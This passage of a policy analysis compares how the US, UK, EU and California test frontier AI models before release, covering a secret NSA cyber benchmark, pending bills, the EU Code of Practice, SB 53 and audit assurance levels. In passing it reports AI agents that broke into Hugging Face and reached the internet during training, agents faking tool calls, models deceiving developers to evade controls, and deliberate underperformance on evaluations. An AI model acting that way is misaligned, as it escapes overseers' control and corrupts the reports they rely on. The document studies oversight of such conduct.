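Under one clause of the order, its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

Ten days after the signing, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to a government directive based on export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that complying in practice meant ending all public access to Fable, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. It adds that opinions on whether the decision was wise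 depend on whom one believes about how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one at a time. Five Democratic senators then asked the White House what standards it was using. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the scheme amounts to "soft compliance", because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

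Developers also face milder pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise that the order has no penalties for developers that stay out, but that they could lose government contracts, early help with cybersecurity or a place among the trusted partners. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that a company can't refuse the label even if it declines to hand over its model. He is right that the NSA needs no consent to apply the label. But before release the NSA can test only a model it has, and the order does not explain how it would get one from an unwilling developer.

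### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to turn this outline into a working framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

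On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review the framework. Gao reports that they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final. Officials told them that the framework would not cover open-weight models for now and that only the companies present would learn the details. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. In October, critics still complained that the order gave no public definition of a covered frontier model.

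The secrecy may also affect competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that knows the rules can plan its release dates around them, while a small one building its first powerful model might not learn that the rules apply to it until the government contacts it.

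Leaving open-weight models out of government testing is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more when a developer can't recall the weights people have downloaded. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that these models increase competition and help defenders. But the government could have offered a voluntary test, which restricts nothing by itself.

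### What a secret benchmark can establish

The benchmark gives the NSA itself strong evidence, because the agency knows the tasks, can compare M with real attacks that no company has seen, and may be better than any developer at drawing out a model's cyber ability. If M completes the tasks, it is dangerous in the way the NSA cares about. If M fails, the NSA still has to ask whether it tried hard enough to draw out that ability, though it at least knows how much effort it made.

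The developer learns less, because officials share assessments "as appropriate" and might tell it that M crossed the threshold without saying which tasks M completed. The developer would then not know which safeguards to strengthen. If the result was wrong, for example because a task's answer had leaked onto the internet, the developer would also have trouble showing that.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from this testing. The order does not require the NSA to announce its designations, and even if the NSA announced them all, a customer could not tell whether an undesignated model had passed the test or never taken it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models have the ability in question, that developers submit 60% of their models, and that the benchmark catches 80% of the submitted models with the ability and flags no others. The NSA would then designate 48 models, and 52 of the remaining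 952 (about 5.5%) would have the ability. If developers submitted every model, the figure would fall to 20 of 920, or about 2.2%.

There are still good reasons for some secrecy. Published tasks end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Publishing tasks built on flaws that aren't publicly known would show foreign governments which flaws the NSA knows about. A developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it, and thieves could use a public ranking of the best hacking models to decide whose weights to steal.

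But these reasons justify keeping the tasks and some of the results secret, not the whole method. The NSA could publish how many tasks it uses, how often it repeats them, how much effort it puts into elicitation, and how many known dangerous models the benchmark catches. That last figure is the positive control Kaur recommends for red-teaming, and it would help outsiders judge the NSA's work without giving an attacker anything useful. Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

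Mingyan Liu makes the main institutional objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She reads the order as having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order's wording is less clear than that, since it also gives the Treasury and CISA a role in setting the threshold. But the agency that makes the final decision still helps write the test, and nobody outside the government checks the test or the decision.

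Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They don't rely on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore probably be good at catching technical errors but less willing to tell a sponsor that its whole approach was wrong. At present, a hospital that the government turns down can't find out why. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would reveal little secret information.

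Even an accurate cyber benchmark would miss other dangers. For example, M's 15-point gain in the biology trial would not count towards designation, even if a biologist found it worrying. Bearman recommends adding biological, chemical and nuclear risks, as well as automated AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to test models that a company keeps for its own use and may never release. The order's access period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so the government might never get access to such a model.

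### The British institute

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) after the first international AI safety summit, in 2023. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and misuse, typically before public release. In cyber tests, they have used versions with reduced safeguards. Levi and colleagues describe the British government's role in testing as more established than the American government's, but voluntary. AISI cannot force a developer to provide a model, and it cannot block a model's release.

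AISI's tests cover more than the NSA's benchmark and have led to published figures. In 16.6% of runs, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included a remark that it might be in a test. This figure is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust other tests of the model, but it would be a poor basis for a veto. Nobody has defined an acceptable rate, and a model that suspects it is being tested may be safer if its output shows this.

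The closest AISI can come to a sanction is publishing its test results. A developer that released a model despite a bad published result would have to explain itself to customers and Parliament. This works only if AISI can publish what it finds, and a developer that expected embarrassment could stop submitting its models for testing.

### The dispute over British access

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), relaying the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A senior US official told *Politico* that the companies were American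 and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) but got no immediate comment from the administration or the companies. The evidence for both the request and its reversal therefore comes largely from newspapers.

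Testing first in the United States has some justification, because a new model may find flaws in American military systems and each additional group with access is another possible source of leaks. But it can leave Britain too little time. If a developer allows 30 days for all government testing and the Americans use all 30, the British get none. The September models were already on sale when *Politico* reported the request, so AISI had apparently lost its chance to test them before release. It could still test the public versions, but the developer's safeguards would hide some of what the models could do.

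Losing a second tester can considerably raise the chance of missing a dangerous model. If each government misses such a model 20% of the time, that is the chance of a miss with the NSA alone. With both governments testing, the chance that both miss it is 4% if their misses are independent, and about 11% if half of each one's misses come from a shared cause. The loss is greater for dangers outside cybersecurity, because the American benchmark does not cover them.

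### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered stronger tests for more than a year. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department for any model above a set amount of computing power (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws.

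Three proposals stood out by early December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
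| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a release depends on | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can also block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. The executive order lets M's developer release M whatever the NSA thinks, but MONITOR would make the developer wait for approval, which a regulator with doubts could withhold. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

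They still consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It is also the only one with a Republican backer, Maloy. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

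An emergency power is much narrower than a requirement for approval. The July version of Trahan's bill, summarised in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after finding in writing that it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have trouble making that finding about M, because its cyber ability is serious but does not extend to the best-defended systems, and its biology result is ambiguous. A licensing regulator could refuse approval because of that ambiguity.

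### Arguments about a binding gate

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that a voluntary test covers only what companies allow. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, argued this in a September letter to the Senate, with signatories as varied as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They want the government to set binding standards and require independent evaluation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs similarly objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord the White House reached with six companies in September left this self-regulation in place. A binding gate would also ease the developers' collective action problem, since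 a careful company would no longer lose ground to a domestic rival that skipped the tests.

The government has already taken a model off the market without published criteria. Legislation could set out in advance what evidence justifies such a step and how a developer can challenge it. This argument, from LawAI, does not depend on distrust of companies. I find it the most persuasive argument for a statute, because it should appeal even to people who think the June directive was a mistake.

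The main argument against a gate is that it causes delay. Trump and Sacks feared that even a voluntary 90-day period would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. A US gate would also do little about a foreign open-weight model that anyone can download. These points count against a slow gate more than a fast one, but a gate's speed depends on the regulator's capacity.

Suppose developers finish 40 models a year, and a full evaluation occupies one team for 30 days. Two teams can then evaluate about 24 models a year, leaving 16 without a full evaluation. If the law lets developers release a model when the regulator misses its deadline, those 16 reach the public without one. If the law requires approval, they wait, however safe they are, and the backlog grows by another 16 the next year.

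The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the proposed mandatory CAISI tests, with a deadline and no power to block release, would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test. Under a licensing law, products would have to wait for approval, and companies would press an overworked regulator to approve them quickly. Either way, Congress would have to pay for testers. An earlier House draft offered $100 million a year for CAISI's standards and an auditing programme, while the executive order relies on existing budgets.

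The companies disagree about how binding a gate should be. Gao reports that OpenAI wants one federal standard instead of differing state laws. Google proposes an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. Anthropic has called for mandatory tests and government power to block high-risk models. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

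A gate at release can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so requiring a licence for release would not have prevented the attack. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before internal deployment. Even that might have been too late, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training.

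## Legal duties before release in the European Union and California

The European Union and California have laws that bind the largest developers, but Congress has not passed a law on testing before release. In both places, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release and then has to explain the decision. EU authorities can restrict the model or take it off the market, while California can only sue the developer for a penalty.

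As CSET explains, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could result from a model's most advanced abilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, gives the practical detail.

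The Code's safety chapter covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law, but doesn't prove that it does. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them, such as by following European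 standards that give a presumption of conformity.

### From framework to acceptable risk

If M's developer has signed, it first needs a framework like the company policies described earlier, but with some compulsory contents. The framework must set out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, who in the company is responsible, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. It must also include a forecast of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

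The developer must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. It must also send any later changes, with reasons, on the same schedule. If this rule had applied when Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the AI Office would have received the new text and the reasons by the day before the release.

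Next, the developer identifies M's risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list is probably why OpenAI's newer governance framework covers loss of control and manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, which the developer should consider if it plans to sell M as a companion for lonely teenagers.

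For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, runs evaluations and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", but the testing rules are stricter. Testers must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and must guard against deliberate underperformance by the model. Under the Code, 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for most evaluations.

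The developer then compares M with its tiers. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, be based on capability and include at least one that M has not reached. The developer must also apply a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. It chooses the size of the margin and has to justify that choice.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like. In this example, a model reaches the tier for AI research if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. Before a company uses such a model internally, a governance board and a third party should approve a safety case. A version from November 2025 adds lighter tests whenever effective compute doubles, and before the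 company gives a model new tools or lets new teams use it.

Suppose M completes six-hour projects half the time, which puts its raw score below METR's tier. If the safety margin assumes that better tools would let M complete projects 50% longer, M counts as a nine-hour model and is in the tier. A 50% margin may be too small, since a better scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's result in one of Anthropic's tests.

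METR's tier for cyberattacks begins at challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Mythos Preview has since completed a network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, so a company with a similar model would probably have to write a higher tier. Adding a tier whenever a model reaches the top one keeps the framework useful for the next model, but it also means that no tier is a permanent stop.

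The developer may go ahead with development, internal use or release only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw M as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the Code sets no maximum level of risk, and the developer doesn't need the AI Office's agreement to proceed.

### Outside testers and the model report

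Independent evaluators must also test M for each systemic risk. The developer can proceed without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty.

It can also do without them if M is "similarly safe" to an older model that qualifies as a reference. M would have to score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and create no materially different route to harm. M would not qualify because it is its developer's largest model, but a routine update might.

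This exemption could let risk build up slowly, because an update that has completed its own assessment can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. If ten successive updates each scored 4% higher than the last, the final one would score about 48% higher than the original (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48), and none would have required testing by outsiders. The AI Office could object that the gains were no longer minor, but only if it noticed the pattern.

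By the day M goes on the market, the developer must give the AI Office a model report. The report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It also covers M's safeguards, the available reports from outside testers, and the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples can easily miss a problem. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts examined. At that rate, five random transcripts would include a faked call about 30% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵), and the AI Office would need about 42 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples, but only if it has a reason to think five are too few.

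The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The developer must redo the assessment before selling a materially changed version, including one changed by adding tools or computing time. Samwald and colleagues thus answer part of the dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without its own system card. If Pro's extra computing time made it materially more capable, OpenAI would owe the AI Office an updated report, though outsiders might still not learn why OpenAI thought Pro was safe.

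### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), writing in Yicai, reports that it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

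The new powers arrived less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have met its reporting deadline. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it becomes aware of its model's involvement, and OpenAI went public the day after it found the link. But by then nine days had passed since the break-in began, and a regulator that relies on such reports can't respond until the developer notices the attack.

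The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), or about one for each recipient.

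In September a spokesman for the European Commission said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Constantin notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, but the agents were in tests, and most of OpenAI's ran on an unreleased research model. However, METR quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle and the duty to manage its risks begin with its main training run. That helps the Commission if OpenAI later sold a version of the research model, but perhaps not otherwise.

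Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### California's lighter law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but lawmakers left that requirement out of its successor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A committee analysis from the California Assembly calls the new approach "very light-touch".

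*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The list does not include manipulation or emotional dependence.

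Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use and international standards. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 doesn't require measurable tiers or a safety margin. A company could probably satisfy the part on outside assessment by writing that it uses outside testers when it sees fit. It can also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new text with a justification.

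The developer must publish a transparency report before or at release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved. A system card with the same information is enough.

A separate rule requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Engineers could therefore use M for almost three months before the state learned of the risk.

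California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so on a plain reading OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception met that last condition. In the EU, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

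SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not protect them if they tell a journalist or an outside evaluator.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or report required information, misleads the public or doesn't follow its own framework. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

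### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, reviews California's SB 53 a year after it passed. By then the law had inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

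These are mostly recommendations about how to carry out the law, and there is still little official evidence of how well it works. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal use from public records requests. Its first annual report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Some of the Carnegie report's writers also have professional ties to the rules it discusses. Ziosi helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, and another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

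### One release under both laws

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train M and plans to release it in California and the EU on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Moment | Duty in the EU | Duty in California | Power to stop M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Notify the Commission that M qualifies; assess risk throughout | Send summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | The AI Office can request documents and test M, but its reach before release is open to dispute; California has none |
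| 1 February | Begin outside tests, to allow 20 business days | None | As above |
| 15 February | Have an approved framework by this date | Have a published framework that covers M | As above |
| 1 March | Release M with a model report, or an interim one | Publish a transparency report | Neither requires approval; the Commission can restrict M's release |
| 22 March | Send the full model report by this date if it was late | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall M |
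| After an incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall M; California has none |

The Commission would therefore struggle to use its power to stop M before release. Before 1 March it has only the framework, which describes the developer's general method rather than M's results, unless it asks for more. To block the release, it would have to suspect a problem, get access to M and finish its own tests before the detailed report arrived. It could more realistically act afterwards, unless people had already downloaded M's weights.

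California's Attorney General could not block M at any of these moments, even if M's safeguards were plainly weak. If the developer had followed its own framework, described the safeguards honestly and filed its reports, SB 53 would not provide grounds for a fine either.

### Judging companies by their own rules

The main criticism of both laws is that they largely hold a company to rules it wrote itself. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the company frameworks low marks, suggest that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than for holding companies accountable. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

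SB 53 may even encourage vague commitments. A company risks a penalty if it promises to pause when a model crosses a stated threshold and then carries on, but it could hardly break a promise to "consider" pausing. Complying with both laws may also not be enough for safety. METR wrote its November example to meet both laws' requirements, yet says it does not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

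The criticism applies less to the EU, where companies need measurable tiers and, in most cases, outside testers for new frontier models. The AI Office can also test a model and reach its own conclusion. But companies set their own thresholds, and the Commission has not yet shown that it will overrule their choices.

Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good fixed rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed an alternative it called "trust but verify", in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for governments to check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves society exposed. METR's eight-hour cyber threshold supports this argument, since a legislature that had enacted it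 in August 2025 would have needed a higher one by April 2026. Some companies had published no framework at all, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, so even a self-written rule gives outsiders something to check.

This is a good argument for letting companies propose the rules, but it depends on governments being able to check them. The EU has the legal power to check but only a small staff. SB 53 gives California no right to test a model, so the state has to rely on company reports, whistleblowers and lawsuits. What it learns also depends on what companies have to report. Under the present definition of an incident, California's first annual report could accurately list no incidents for a year in which models under test broke into several companies.

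## Outside auditors and levels of assurance

The EU and California both rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, so someone has to check those reports. Outsiders can do this in three roles. A tester examines the model itself, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. A reviewer examines the developer's own tests and the conclusions it drew from them. An auditor examines whether the organisation follows its procedures, for example whether the people who approved M's release had seen the evidence.

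A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Testing a model can't reveal a gap like the one at OpenAI, where the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the agents' message board. An auditor who read the alert logs and interviewed staff might have found it.

People often use the word "audit" for all three jobs. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. The outside evaluators that the EU's Code requires are mainly testers, while certification against ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI.

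### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose an audit that combines all three jobs. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would have access to non-public information.

The audit would cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can still be misleading. The public model may behave well while a riskier research model runs inside the company. The developer may loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly.

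Auditors need time and access to rule out such mistakes, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table adapts their sample conclusions to M.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What an auditor could truthfully conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of M, with filters on or off; some internal documents | "In three weeks of tests, we found no sign that M can reliably guide a novice through weapons work" | Better elicitation might succeed; staff may not follow the documents |
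| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of M's internals; test logs, safety cases and decision records; staff interviews | "We repeated a sample of the developer's tests, and it followed its release procedure for M" | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | "We can see every major training run, and the computing records rule out a large hidden one" | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
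| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including surprise inspections and checks on hardware | "The developer kept to the agreed limits, even if it tried to evade us" | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors rely on the company's own claims. At AAL-1, they accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mostly on evidence they have gathered themselves, and they check that the model on sale is the one they examined. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a determined company could still deceive the auditors.

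Suppose M's developer ran 60 evaluations and misreported three. An auditor who repeats ten of the 60, chosen at random, has about a 43% chance of picking at least one of the three. If the developer can influence which ten the auditor picks, the chance could be close to zero.

AAL-3 auditors can examine any system or decision, and their certification lapses when something important changes. At AAL-4, several independent teams audit the company, assuming it is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

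They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given some investment. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates are also very uncertain. For companies this large, the shortage of qualified auditors probably limits auditing more than the price does.

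### Which level METR's reviews reached

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. The review examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

Three contributors to the auditing proposal work at METR, so the rating is not wholly independent, but AAL-1 is the lowest level, which hardly favors METR. At that level, METR could judge whether Anthropic's argument was convincing given the evidence it had seen, but could not confirm that Anthropic had shown it everything that mattered.

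The more recent *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) probably falls short of AAL-1. The reviewers, who call their work relatively lightweight, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, whereas an AAL-1 audit would normally include tests on several versions of the model.

METR had much deeper access for its reports of 5 November 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

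This access resembles AAL-2, but the work covered one kind of risk rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. Anthropic had announced METR's new access only three weeks earlier, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. Unless the work began well before the announcement, AAL-1 with unusually deep access seems a fair rating.

The access still changed what the public learned. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers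 better. Readers of the public report could not have detected this difference, which matters because a doubling of speed is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

METR has also rejected Anthropic's reasoning, finding in May 2026 that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence out of its report.

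### What outside testers get in practice

Few outsiders get as much access as METR had in November. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, and surveyed them about outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the survey. Their answers are self-reported, and the four companies that didn't respond may well give testers less access.

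At least two companies said the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks, less than the EU Code's 20 business days. Google DeepMind gave testers a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro without the filters relevant to their field. Other answers describe deeper access, to versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers had higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but companies still capped the number of requests, which can restrict elicitation.

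The timing of outside tests also varied. One company's finished before broad internal use of the model, and another's finished afterwards. Tests that finish afterwards can still inform the decision to release a model, but not the decision to let staff use it.

Google DeepMind also told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and had not mentioned them in the model card summary. The changes may well have been harmless, but an AAL-2 auditor would have checked that.

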